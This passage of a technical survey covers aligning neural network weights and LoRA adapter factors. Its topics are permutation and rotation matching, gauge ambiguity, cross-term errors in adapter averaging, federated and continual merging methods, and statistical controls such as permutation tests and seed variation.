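Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. Theus and colleagues used an earlier method of this kind, based on correlations between units. Learned matching starts from the weight-matching solution and adjusts the rotation and the permutations by gradient descent to lower the loss of the averaged network.

The table shows the barriers for small vision transformers on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for six-layer GPT-2 models trained on books.

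| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching removed the barrier completely for the vision transformers, but only when it could rotate the residual stream. Activation matching did worst of the three methods, but the methods also differ in the maps they allow, so this does not show that activations are a poorer guide than weights. Sweeney's smaller experiment isolates the effect of allowing sign flips. Between two 10-million-parameter RMSNorm models trained from different seeds, the barrier was 1.68 without alignment, 0.66 with a permutation and 0.42 with a signed permutation.

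Theus and colleagues also found that learned matching barely changed the permutations of heads and feed-forward units, so the improvement came mainly from the rotation of the residual stream. They call the corrections minor because most of the rotation angles were below 45 degrees. That may be small compared with a random rotation, but a 45-degree error is large when comparing columns, as the rotated pair showed. So a map that is good enough as a starting point for learning may be too inaccurate for comparing factors.

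Li and Shen repeated the comparison on larger, publicly available models. The Pythia models come in pairs of the same size, one trained on the original dataset and one on a version without duplicates. The last row shows their own method, dual learned matching, which transforms both networks instead of one. They prove that this gives no more freedom than transforming one network, but it seems easier to optimize. They measure the barrier relative to the average of the two networks' losses, which makes little difference when the losses are similar.

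| Method | ViT-Large | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.48 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Weight matching had worked fairly well on small models, but here it barely lowered the barrier and sometimes raised it. Dual learned matching kept the barrier low for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but left a barrier of 1.53 between two versions of OLMo-7B.

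A low barrier is weaker evidence of a correspondence than it seems, because learned matching is trained on the same kind of data used to measure the barrier. For the language models, that data was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The two Pythia-1B models have a perplexity of about 17.7 on it, where lower is better. After alignment, a mixture with 90% of one model's weights and 10% of the other's reached about 13. The alignment transformations cannot improve either model by itself, so the matching must have tuned the mixtures to WikiText. On other tasks, the averaged model remained far behind the originals. It correctly answered 64.4% of the questions in SciQ, a science test, compared with 83.9% for an original model and 35.5% for an average without alignment.

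Learned matching can be unreliable for comparing factors because it optimizes the map to make the averaged network perform well, and that map may not pair coordinates that have the same function. One safeguard is to learn the map separately on two datasets and check that the results agree before interpreting any factor.

### Rotating attention heads

Once the residual streams match, the heads' inner coordinates still need alignment. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses rotations of them to merge models. Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, extend the method to grouped-query attention, with one query-key rotation per group:

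1. For each group, add up the products of corresponding matrices from the two models, M = Σ_k W_Q,k^(1) W_Q,k^(2)T + W_K^(1) W_K^(2)T, where k runs over the query heads in the group.
2. Compute the SVD M = UΣV^T and set R = UV^T, the Procrustes solution.
3. Multiply the second model's query matrices and key matrix on the left by R.
4. Find the number α that brings the scales closest when it multiplies the queries and 1/α multiplies the keys. This means solving a fourth-degree equation.

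The values and outputs of each group get their own rotation in the same way, but a single α cannot undo every stretching of the inner coordinates. For the value-output side, we can take the shared value matrix as A and stack the output matrices of the group's heads on top of one another as B. A and B form an ordinary matrix pair with inner dimension d_h, so balancing them before the rotation removes all the stretching.

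Horoi and colleagues tested the alignment by transferring reasoning skill between models. They subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from those of Nemotron-Nano, a reasoning model built on it, and added the difference to Tulu3-8B. Without alignment, this raised Tulu3's average across six benchmarks of mathematics and other reasoning from 29.3% to 63.3%. When they aligned Tulu3 to the Llama model before the transfer, the average reached 63.8% using activations and 64.4% using weights. Compared with the transfer without alignment, weight-based alignment added 5.3 points on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, but lost 1.3 points on OlympiadBench.

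All these models descend from Llama-3.1-Base, so they already largely shared their coordinates. This explains why the transfer worked without alignment, but it also means the experiment cannot show how well the method aligns networks trained from scratch.

The query-key rotation also isn't exact for Llama models, because they use RoPE and a general R mixes RoPE's planes. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that, for typical weights, the only changes to the query-key pair that preserve attention's output are the per-plane changes described earlier and the reordering of heads. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) reaches the same result for grouped heads. Mixing planes probably did little damage in this experiment, since the fitted rotations between such closely related models should be near the identity, but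 it could do much more between networks trained from scratch.

The exact alternative is simpler than the full Procrustes solution. For each plane, take the matching 2-by-2 block of M, with entries m11, m12, m21 and m22. The best rotation angle φ satisfies

tan φ = (m21 - m12) / (m11 + m22),

with φ in the quadrant where sin φ has the sign of the numerator and cos φ the sign of the denominator. Reflections are not allowed here, because a reflected plane would turn the wrong way as the distance between tokens grows. Some implementations pair coordinate i with coordinate i + d_h/2 instead of with its neighbour, so it is necessary to check which entries of M form a block.

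With RoPE, two heads can have the same product W_Q^T W_K and still give different scores when the tokens are at different positions. The earlier matching of heads should therefore compare W_Q^T Θ(n) W_K at several distances n.

### How errors in the outer map become factor differences

No later step can correct an error in Q, because such an error puts the columns of B in the wrong outer coordinates and the gauge matrix R can only recombine those columns.

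An error in the estimated map can look like a difference between the networks. Suppose two networks both contain the reference layer, but the map swaps the second and third output coordinates. The product 4e1e1^T + e2e2^T then becomes 4e1e1^T + e3e2^T, which is exactly the weak change. Someone who trusted the map would report that the weaker component had moved to a new output, and the column-space correlations of 1 and 0 would appear to support this. If the map instead reverses the sign of the second output coordinate, the product becomes 4e1e1^T - e2e2^T, whose cosine with the reference is 15/17, or about 0.88. Comparing column spaces would not reveal this error, because the second column still lies along the same axis.

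Mismatched stream coordinates lower the cosine even between identical layers. If a fraction p of the coordinates is mismatched and the weights are spread evenly over uncorrelated coordinates, a matrix that only reads from the stream or only writes to it has a cosine of about 1 - p with its counterpart. A value-output product does both, so its cosine is about (1 - p)^2. If the mismatched coordinates have the right partner but the wrong sign, the cosine for a matrix that only reads or only writes is about 1 - 2p. Sweeney's chained maps for Qwen after 1,500 steps matched 91.1% of coordinates, which would give identical layers a cosine of 0.91 for these matrices and 0.83 for value-output products. The direct maps matched 60.3%, which would give 0.60 and 0.36.

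Rotation errors have a similar effect. If Q is wrong by an angle θ in every plane, the cosine is cos θ for a matrix on one side of the stream and about cos^2 θ for a value-output product. An error of 20 degrees gives 0.94 and 0.88 respectively, and an error of 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.50.

The pattern across layers helps to separate such errors from real differences. A mismatched stream coordinate affects every matrix that reads or writes it, so it will stand out in many layers, which we would not expect from a real change in one layer. If the map is a rotation Q, we can fit a correction to Q from all layers except the one in question, then apply it to that layer. If the difference shrinks, at least part of it came from the map, because the correction was not fitted to that layer.

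## What averaging adapters shows about misaligned factors

Averaging the factors of several runs is a way to test whether they are aligned. If the runs differ only by gauge, they all produced the same update. Averaging their factors without aligning them damages that update, and aligning them first prevents this. Many experiments provide relevant evidence because practitioners average adapters to combine skills or to pool training on separate data. All adapters in these experiments share one frozen base model, so their outer coordinates already match.

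### The error from averaging factors

Suppose N runs have factors B_i and A_i, with averages B̄ and Ā. The correct average update is the mean of the products B_iA_i. Averaging the factors first gives

B̄Ā = (1/N^2) Σ_i Σ_j B_i A_j,

which contains cross terms B_iA_j that connect one run's inputs to another run's outputs. To find the resulting error, expand (B_i - B_j)(A_i - A_j) into B_iA_i + B_jA_j - B_iA_j - B_jA_i and sum over all i and j. The first two terms add up to 2N Σ_i B_iA_i and the last two to -2N^2 B̄Ā. Rearranging gives

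B̄Ā - (1/N) Σ_i B_iA_i = -(1/(2N^2)) Σ_i Σ_j (B_i - B_j)(A_i - A_j).

For two runs, the error is -¼(B1 - B2)(A1 - A2). With unequal weights λ and 1 - λ, the ¼ becomes λ(1 - λ). *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) writes out the cross terms for two adapters of a model that grades answers, and merges the products to avoid them. According to the paper, merging the factors gives the same result as merging the products only if one adapter gets all the weight or the adapters share a factorization. Sharing one factor is enough, because either B1 - B2 or A1 - A2 is then zero.

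For the rotated pair, B2 = B1R and A2 = R^T A1, so the averaged factors have the product ¼B1(2I + R + R^T)A1. At rank 2, a rotation by an angle θ satisfies R + R^T = (2 cos θ)I, so this product is cos^2(θ/2) times the correct one. Averaging the factors of two identical layers therefore gives a layer that is 15% too weak at 45 degrees and half the correct strength at 90 degrees. At 180 degrees, the factors cancel. Rescaling can make the average too strong. The columns 2e1 and 20e1 average to 11e1, and the rows 2e1 and 0.2e1 average to 1.1e1, so the strong component grows from 4 to 12.1.

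| Pair averaged with the reference | Distance between the products | Error from averaging the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0 | 0.60 |
| Rescaled | 0 | 8.10 |
| Weak change | 1.41 | 0 |
| Re-paired | 5.83 | 0 |

Averaging the factors produces an error for the two layers that are identical to the reference, but not for the two that differ from it, because each of the latter shares a factor with the reference. After balancing and joint Procrustes alignment, the error is zero for all four layers. In general, the error for two aligned runs is at most one eighth of the squared Procrustes residual, because the norm of a matrix product never exceeds the product of the norms.

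### Rotating factors before each average

In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current factors to all clients, each client trains them on its own data, and the server combines the results. The mean of N products can have rank up to Nr, so an adapter of rank r may not be able to represent it exactly. The simplest method, FedIT, averages B and A separately, which leaves the cross terms in the product.

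Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, add a rotation before the average:

1. Each client trains the global factors from the previous round.
2. In odd rounds, the client finds the rotation R that brings its A closest to the previous global A. In even rounds, it does the same for B. Both are Procrustes problems with a closed-form solution.
3. The client weakens the rotation by taking the rotation matrix nearest to (1 - λ)I + λR. With λ = 0 nothing changes, and λ = 1 gives the full rotation.
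4. It applies the weakened rotation to both factors, which leaves their product unchanged, and sends them to the server.

If the mixture in step 3 has the SVD UΣV^T, the nearest rotation is UV^T. The paper's formula gives the transpose, which would rotate the factors in the wrong direction, so an implementation should follow the definition instead.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model, at rank 4 on five language understanding tasks, with the data split unevenly among the clients. They compared FedRot-LoRA with FedIT, FFA-LoRA, RoLoRA and FlexLoRA. FFA-LoRA freezes A at its random starting values, and RoLoRA trains B and A in alternate rounds. Neither has cross-term error, because all clients share the frozen factor. FlexLoRA averages the products and uses an SVD to cut the result back to rank r. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks and three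 seeds.

| Method | 3 clients | 10 clients | 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.768 |
| FlexLoRA | 0.870 | 0.797 | 0.707 |
| FFA-LoRA | 0.845 | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| RoLoRA | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.824 |
| FedRot-LoRA | 0.893 | 0.882 | 0.873 |

FedRot-LoRA's advantage over FedIT is clearest with 50 clients, where it raised accuracy from 0.673 to 0.859 on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With three clients, about two thirds of the average gain came from a single task, QQP, on which FedIT's accuracy varied widely between seeds. FedRot-LoRA also did best on code generation with Llama 3-8B, scoring 0.409 compared with 0.288 for FedIT. But FFA-LoRA, which removes the cross terms by freezing a factor, achieved most of the same improvement, with a score of 0.385.

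With three clients, FedRot-LoRA's aggregation error was 9 to 27 times lower than FedIT's, depending on the task. On QNLI and MNLI, FedIT appears to have used four times FedRot-LoRA's learning rate. Larger steps move the clients further apart, and the error is a product of two differences between clients, so part of the reduction on these tasks may come from the learning rate rather than the rotation. On the other three tasks, where the learning rates match, the error was 9 to 16 times lower.

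In a control experiment to isolate the effect of gauge, each client applied a random rotation to its factors before averaging, which left its own product unchanged. Accuracy fell to 0.318 on MNLI, slightly below chance for three labels, and to 0.541 on SST-2, which has two labels. This collapse is expected from the algebra. If N clients have the same update and each rotates its factors independently at random, the cross terms cancel on average, and the product of the averaged factors is only 1/N of the correct update. With three clients, each round would therefore remove about two thirds of what the clients had learned.

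Large misalignments therefore destroy an average. But all clients start each round from the same factors and have only one round to drift apart, so the control does not show that ordinary training causes misalignments this large.

### How much of the gain comes from gauge

If clients differed only by gauge, full rotation (λ = 1) would be best. For two identical layers whose factors are 45 degrees apart, λ = 0.5 halves the angle and leaves the average 4% too small, while λ = 1 removes the error. In the experiments, however, intermediate values of λ worked best, and full rotation lowered accuracy on MNLI and QQP.

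Zhang and colleagues suggest that the global factors are a noisy reference in early rounds. Another likely reason is that the rotation also responds to real differences in what clients have learned. Rotating A towards the old A also rotates B, possibly away from the other clients' B. Their theory includes this drawback, which grows with λ^2. They prove that a small enough λ lowers an upper bound on the error, but not that it lowers the error itself. The tuned settings fit this explanation, since the best λ on MNLI was 0.8 when the clients had similar data and 0.4 when their data differed most.

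Aligning only one factor throughout training was worse than no alignment. On SST-2, accuracy was 0.883 when A was aligned in every round and 0.879 when B was, compared with 0.953 for FedIT, which aligns neither. Both variants also scored below FedIT on QNLI and MNLI. The re-paired example shows how this can happen. Its B already agrees with the reference B, so plain averaging is exact. Aligning A alone swaps the two components, so the columns of B no longer agree and averaging produces an error of 0.79. FedRot-LoRA rules out this swap because it is a reflection, but a rotation can cause the same kind of damage. Alternating between the factors avoids permanently favouring one. Aligning both jointly would be the more natural solution, but the ablations do not include it.

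The choice of reference also mattered more than it would if the clients' factors differed only by gauge. In that case, aligning full-rank layers to any common reference that determines the rotation would make the factors agree. But accuracy on MNLI was 0.876 when the clients aligned to the previous round's global factors, and 0.866, the same as without alignment, when they used those from two rounds earlier.

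The gain from rotation also did not grow with the rotational freedom. A rank-2 adapter has one free rotation angle and a rank-24 adapter has 276, yet the gain over FedIT on MNLI fell from 0.033 at rank 2 to 0.015 at rank 24. This comparison is rough because FedIT's results at rank 2 varied a lot. On QNLI with three clients, the aggregation error fell about 15-fold, but accuracy stayed at 0.926. Rotation clearly helps in this setting, particularly with many clients, but the evidence does not establish that removing gauge differences is the main reason.

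### Averaging products instead of factors

FlexLoRA averages the products of the clients' factors, and rotating a client's factors doesn't change their product, so FlexLoRA should have a large advantage if gauge is the main problem. Yet it scored below FedIT in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and number of clients, probably because it cuts the average back to low rank. With 50 clients of rank 4, the average can have rank 200, but FlexLoRA keeps only four directions.

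Two other results support this explanation. On MNLI with three clients, FlexLoRA was 0.033 below FedIT at rank 2 but 0.007 above it at rank 24, where truncation probably removes less of the average. FlexLoRA was also slightly ahead when the clients had nearly uniform data, which presumably made their products more alike. Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. FlexLoRA's poor scores therefore show only that a low-rank average can lose more through truncation than through cross terms, not that cross terms are harmless.

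Chen and colleagues propose GLoRA, which stores the average in a shared basis. The server keeps a matrix U with perpendicular columns of length one and a matrix Z of coordinates, and the global update is UZ. The server projects each client's update B_iA_i onto this basis before averaging. The projection U^T B_iA_i depends only on the product B_iA_i, so the average has no cross terms and doesn't depend on any client's gauge. The projection discards the part of the average update that lies outside the span of U's columns. U can have more columns than a client's rank, and the server then derives an adapter of suitable rank for each client.

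*FLoRG* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) changes the adapter itself. Its update is L A^T A R, where all clients share the fixed matrices L and R and train only A. The server averages the matrices A^T A, which stay the same if A is replaced by OA for an orthogonal matrix O. It then has to recover a new A from the average, and many choices are possible. FLoRG uses Procrustes to choose the one closest to the previous round's A. Meng and colleagues argue that a different choice would change the path of the next round of training.

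Under the paper's gradient descent update, rotation alone cannot have this effect, because the gradients rotate along with A. The alignment could matter with Adam, or when the average has a higher rank than A. In the higher-rank case, no alignment matrix can satisfy Meng and colleagues' condition, because at most r columns can be perpendicular in r dimensions. Any matrix that reduces the rank must discard some directions, so the alignment affects which parts of the update are kept.

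Meng and colleagues report that FLoRG is more accurate than FedIT, FFA-LoRA and three other methods on language understanding tasks, with up to 2,041 times less communication. FLoRG also replaces the usual two factors with one and averages differently, so its lead over these methods cannot measure the effect of Procrustes alignment alone.

### Merging adapters from successive tasks

In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. SOAR, a method by Singh and colleagues, uses a single adapter for all tasks and keeps the rows of A perpendicular and of length one during training. After each task, it rotates the old B to match the new one and mixes the two column by column. It retains more of an old column if its cosine with the new one is high and the difference between them is small.

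SOAR keeps only the new A, so it multiplies the rotated B_old R^T by A_new. A gauge transformation would also rotate A_old, giving (B_old R^T)(R A_old), which equals the old update B_old A_old. SOAR therefore preserves the old update only if A_new = R A_old, which holds when the two adapters differ only by gauge. Otherwise, the merge changes what the old adapter computed, even before any mixing.

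SOAR's merge can lose the reference layer entirely, even when it retains all the old columns of B. When the rows of A are perpendicular unit vectors, the reference and re-paired layers have the same B, with columns 4e1 and e2. The best rotation is then the identity and all column cosines are 1, so SOAR's rule retains the old columns completely. But the merged layer uses the new A, so it equals the re-paired layer. Singh and colleagues justify treating A and B differently by citing earlier observations that A changes less across tasks than B does.

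SOAR was tested on Qwen3-8B with three sets of tasks. The ablation compares it with SLAO, the best of the earlier methods tested. SLAO orthogonalizes A with a QR decomposition and mixes all columns of B with the same weight. The table gives the average accuracy across all tasks after training on the last one.

| Treatment of A | Merging of B | Standard benchmark | Large number of tasks | SuperNI |
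|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR (SLAO) | Same weight for all columns | 85.99 | 68.49 | 47.84 |
| Perpendicular during training | Same weight for all columns | 86.21 | 69.13 | 48.40 |
| QR | Aligned, separate weights | 87.67 | 70.02 | 49.29 |
| Perpendicular during training (SOAR) | Aligned, separate weights | 89.48 | 70.96 | 51.59 |

A second ablation separates the effect of alignment from that of the column weights by measuring forgetting on SuperNI, a varied set of instruction-following tasks. Without alignment, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 5.10 points after training on later ones. Alignment alone reduced the drop to 4.58 points, a small benefit, and adding the column weights reduced it by another 1.67 points, about three times as much. The column weights depend on alignment because they compare columns by position, and the main ablations do not test them without it.

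Alignment had a much larger effect in *ChainLoRA* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). ChainLoRA writes each task's update as coefficients times a carrier, a matrix with perpendicular unit rows that it computes from A. Each task starts from the previous task's carrier, which helps keep the rows in corresponding positions. After the last task, ChainLoRA computes a shared carrier from an SVD of all the carriers and uses Procrustes alignment to rotate it towards the last task's carrier. The table gives average scores for Llama-2-7B-chat.

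| Merging rule | Standard benchmark | Large number of tasks | SuperNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum of updates | 65.0 | 67.6 | 28.8 |
| Shared carrier, no rotation | 55.6 | 0 on two of three task orders | 11.3 |
| Shared carrier, rotated | 80.1 | 75.5 | 33.8 |

The rotation changes the basis within the shared carrier's subspace but not the subspace itself. Without it, each task's coefficients multiply the wrong directions. The experiment is good evidence that a mismatched basis can ruin a merge. However, the SVD in the merging step introduces this mismatch, so the experiment does not show how misaligned the trained factors were.

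Yin and colleagues also warn that two carriers may already be orthogonal yet appear to interfere only because their bases are misaligned, and that penalizing this apparent interference could itself cause forgetting. Whether this happens depends on the measure. If the subspaces of carriers P and Q are perpendicular, PQ^T is zero in every basis, so its norm cannot show false interference. ChainLoRA's penalty instead computes ||PE^T||^2 / ||E||^2, where E = Q - P, and this does depend on the basis. It always equals 0.5 for perpendicular subspaces, but it equals 1 for the same subspace in two different bases, although the subspace has not changed. The warning is therefore right for differences between carriers, but only when the carriers share directions.

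### Merging finished adapters

Karuturi and colleagues put each adapter in the SVD standard form before averaging. They report that on LLaMA-3-8B, this gauge-aligned merging did significantly better than plain factor averaging and matched task arithmetic, which adds whole updates, while using a fraction of the computing resources. They conclude that common merging methods suffer from gauge ambiguity, not from a fundamental incompatibility between tasks.

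This explanation does not hold in general. Task arithmetic already works with the products of the factors, so any accuracy it loses compared with the separate adapters must have another cause. One possible cause is that the internal representations of LoRA-tuned models align less well with one another than those of fully fine-tuned models. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) attributes this argument to the paper behind KnOTS, an earlier merging method. A model's representations do not depend on how its updates are factored, so gauge alignment cannot fix this misalignment.

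Averaging adapters in standard form can also leave cross-term errors when singular values are close. In the earlier near-tie example, the averaged layer is about 15% too weak, even with the best choice of signs. A Procrustes step after balancing prevents this.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) aligns adapters before averaging them. It writes each update as USV^T, rotates U and V separately towards a reference, and adjusts S to absorb both rotations, so each adapter's product stays the same. It then averages each of the three matrices across adapters. If all adapters share the subspaces spanned by U and V, the result equals the average of the products. Otherwise, as the paper notes, the result still combines factors from different adapters. Alignment can therefore remove all cross-term error between equivalent adapters, but not generally between different ones.

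### Using merging to compare runs

A successful merge is weak evidence that two runs learned the same thing. SOAR and ChainLoRA combine adapters for different tasks, such as sorting news by topic and judging reviews, and alignment improved those merges too. Two updates that act on different inputs can work well together even if their products are perpendicular. A failed merge of raw factors is just as ambiguous, because it can happen even when the layers are identical.

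A more informative test is to average the raw factors, the aligned factors and the products from the same runs, and evaluate each average. If the averaged products work well and the averaged raw factors do not, the cross terms caused the damage. They may come from gauge or from real differences between the runs, so an improvement after alignment is not enough to identify the cause. If the averaged products also fail although each run works well by itself, gauge cannot be the cause, and the runs may have found different solutions.

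*TwistedMerge* (2026) describes a way to test the merging rule itself. It takes five groups of eight trained rank-4 adapters for an image classifier and changes their factors without changing their products. It transforms the factors by rotations or reflections, positive rescalings, and general invertible matrices, with 20 random draws of each kind per group, for a total of 300 tests. Each test measures how far the merged update moves and how often the predictions change. Both should be zero, up to rounding, if the rule is invariant under GL(r), the group of invertible r × r matrices. A rule that aligns the factors only by rotation before averaging would generally fail the rescaling tests. The adapters cover only one layer, and the paper calls for a test on multilayer transformers before drawing conclusions about performance.

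## Deciding whether a remaining difference is real

Two separately trained runs almost never match exactly after alignment, and the remaining difference means little by itself. To interpret it, we need to compare it with the differences the same procedure gives for two copies of one layer, two unrelated layers, and two training runs that differ only in their random seed. We also need to know whether it changes the model's behaviour on new data.

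### Positive controls

A positive control is a comparison with a known answer. The simplest one compares a run with a copy of itself after a random GL(r) transformation. The earlier check of the Procrustes code used the same comparison, but this control tests the whole procedure, starting with loading the files. The products should agree up to rounding error, and the aligned factors should coincide.

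A random rotation cannot reveal a missing balancing step, so a better test uses R = O1 D O2, where O1 and O2 are random orthogonal matrices and D is diagonal with entries between 0.1 and 10. With this R, relative errors of about 10^-5 are normal in single precision.

Code that always reports a perfect match would also pass this test. So we should also introduce a real difference, for example by changing the copy's B until its product has changed by 5%, and check that the procedure reports 5%.

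Sweeney ran a control of this kind on model merging. Averaging two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 0.912 accuracy on AG News, a news classification task. After Sweeney applied a random signed permutation to one version's coordinates, the average scored only 0.270. Aligning the coordinates restored accuracy to 0.913 when the alignment included signs, but gave only 0.249 when it did not.

An exact copy is the easiest case, however. A harder control applies a known transformation before training and tests whether the procedure can still find it afterwards, as Sweeney's checkpoint experiments did. With Adam, the transformation should be a signed permutation, because a general rotation would change the training.

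### How similar unrelated factors look

Unrelated factors do not score zero. For two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the mean squared canonical correlation is r/d on average:

1. The mean squared correlation is ||Q1^T Q2||^2 / r, which equals tr(P1 P2) / r, where P1 and P2 are the projectors onto the two subspaces.
2. Hold P1 fixed and average over all positions of the second subspace. No direction is special, so the average of P2 is a multiple of the identity.
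3. P2 always has trace r, so that multiple is r/d.
4. The expected value is therefore tr(P1)(r/d)/r = r/d, because P1 also has trace r.

For r = 16 and d = 4,096, this is 0.004. The largest of the 16 correlations is much higher, about 0.12, so a study that reports only the largest needs a different baseline.

Procrustes alignment has its own chance level, which is the similarity expected between unrelated matrices after alignment. Let X and Y be d-by-r matrices with independent standard normal entries, and define their similarity after alignment as the sum of the singular values of X^T Y, divided by ||X|| ||Y||. A perfect match has similarity 1.

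1. Each entry of X^T Y is a sum of d products with mean 0 and variance 1, so it has a standard deviation of √d. When d is much larger than r, X^T Y behaves like √d times an r-by-r matrix G of independent normal entries.
2. For large r, the singular values of G/√r follow the quarter-circle law, whose density is √(4 - x^2)/π between 0 and 2. Its mean is 8/(3π), or about 0.85.
3. The singular values of X^T Y therefore add up to about 0.85 r√r √d.
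4. Both norms are close to √(dr), so their product is dr. Dividing gives 0.85√(r/d).

With r = 64 and d = 1,024, two unrelated factors have a similarity of 0.21. For a joint fit of B and A, d + k replaces d, so the similarity between unrelated factors is 0.04 for r = 16 and d = k = 4,096. This similarity is lower when a few singular values dominate.

More flexible alignment raises this level because it picks the best result from a larger set of transformations. The table shows the effect for unrelated factors with r = 64 and d = 1,024.

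| Permitted alignment of one factor | Similarity by chance |
|---|---|
| None | Typically within 0.004 of zero |
| Signed permutation | At most about 0.08 |
| Rotation or reflection | 0.21 |
| Any linear map | 0.25 |

The last value is √(r/d), because a least-squares fit captures a fraction r/d of the squared norm of random columns. If we also fit a rotation of the outer coordinates to this one factor, the level can reach 1, since such a rotation can turn B2 into B1 whenever B1^T B1 = B2^T B2. A similarity of 0.25 could therefore be strong evidence of a relationship under one procedure and no evidence under another.

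Activation comparisons have the same problem, with the number of inputs in place of d and the width of the layer in place of r. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested how much this problem had affected the claim that image and language models converge as they grow. The CKA similarity between the two kinds of model correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before correction for chance and 0.45 after. With Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. With a measure of whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85, so part of the claim still held.

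### Permutation tests for a Procrustes fit

The formulas assume random entries, which trained factors do not have. A permutation test estimates the chance level from the factors themselves:

1. Balance both pairs, align them, and record the similarity.
2. Shuffle the rows of B2 and, separately, the columns of A2. This destroys the correspondence between outer coordinates but keeps the singular values.
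3. Align the shuffled pair from scratch and record its similarity. Reusing the original R would make the chance level too low.
4. Repeat K times. If m shuffles score at least as high as the real pair, the p-value is (m + 1)/(K + 1).

Adding 1 to both counts prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001.

Ecologists have long used such a test, called PROTEST, to compare tables of measurements from the same sites. In *How well do multivariate data sets match?*, Peres-Neto and Jackson (2001) found in simulations that PROTEST detected associations at least as well as the Mantel test, which compares distance matrices. According to *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence* (2013), PROTEST has roughly the same power as a test based on the RV coefficient, which is closely related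 to CKA.

The standard R function *protest* can report a perfect match between adapters whose updates differ in size, because it makes two changes that are not gauge transformations. According to vegan's *Procrustes Rotation of Two Configurations and PROTEST*, the function scales both matrices to the same size, and the underlying routine also shifts them to a common centre.

An analyst who searches many layers and reports the best match must include that search in the test, because testing each pair of layers separately and then picking the best gives too many false positives. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, repeat the search, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure with 500 shuffles. Canonical correlations raise a similar issue. *Permutation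 Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) treats how to re-estimate the components in each shuffle and which statistic to use as separate decisions that affect the test's validity.

Shuffling also assumes that the outer coordinates are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. In trained networks, some coordinates may have large weights in every run, whatever the task. Two unrelated adapters would then look more similar than shuffled ones only because their large rows are in the same places. One can restrict the shuffling to coordinates with similar norms, or use adapters for unrelated tasks on the same base as the comparison. The second option is usually more convincing, because it preserves everything that any two adapters on that base have in common.

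Even a valid test shows only that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, and the effect may still be very small. Pulici and colleagues calculate that random updates of the same shapes as theirs would have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.00002. The smallest cosine among their 11,175 pairs of adapters was 192 of these standard deviations above zero, so the adapters are certainly related. But the average cosine was only 0.0066, which means they are almost perpendicular.

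A small p-value therefore shows only that two runs are more alike than unrelated ones, not that they are the same. Testing whether they are the same requires the opposite null hypothesis. Jasa, Bergmann and colleagues (2025) describe such a test for random networks in *Procrustes Problems on Random Matrices*. They assume that two networks have the same underlying features and reject this if the Procrustes distance is too large. To set the limit, they simulate many networks from the fitted features and measure how far apart equivalent ones typically are. We have no comparable formula for simulating a trained adapter, but we can train it again with another seed.

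Jasa and colleagues also show that the Frobenius norm can be the same for one badly misaligned direction as for moderate errors in all directions, whereas the spectral norm is sensitive mainly to the former. Aligning with the usual Frobenius solution and then computing the spectral norm of the remaining difference worked well in their tests.

### Comparing conditions with several seeds

One run per condition cannot show whether changing the training data, the loss or the rank changed what an adapter learned, because two runs in the same condition also differ. With one seed, an error measure in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, a difference of 14 test items. With three new seeds, the averages for the four training-set sizes were all between 0.0397 and 0.0407, a difference of one item.

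The spread across seeds must also be measured in both conditions. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) compares LoRA with a variant, PivotLoRA, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. PivotLoRA scored 3.4, 7.2 and 3.0 points higher on three seeds, and the paper notes that even the smallest gain exceeds LoRA's own spread of 0.19 points. But PivotLoRA's scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so LoRA's spread alone understates how much the gain varies between seeds. The paper's p-value of about 10^-7 is calculated with test questions as the sample, so it is little evidence about new seeds. A paired t-test on the three differences gives p = 0.08. The gain is probably real, but three seeds support it less firmly than the smaller p-value suggests.

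The spread across seeds can vary greatly between settings. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, the standard deviation was 0.00007 for four runs at rank 16 and 0.00109 for nine runs at rank 32. The learning rate of one part of the model also differed, so rank may not be the cause.

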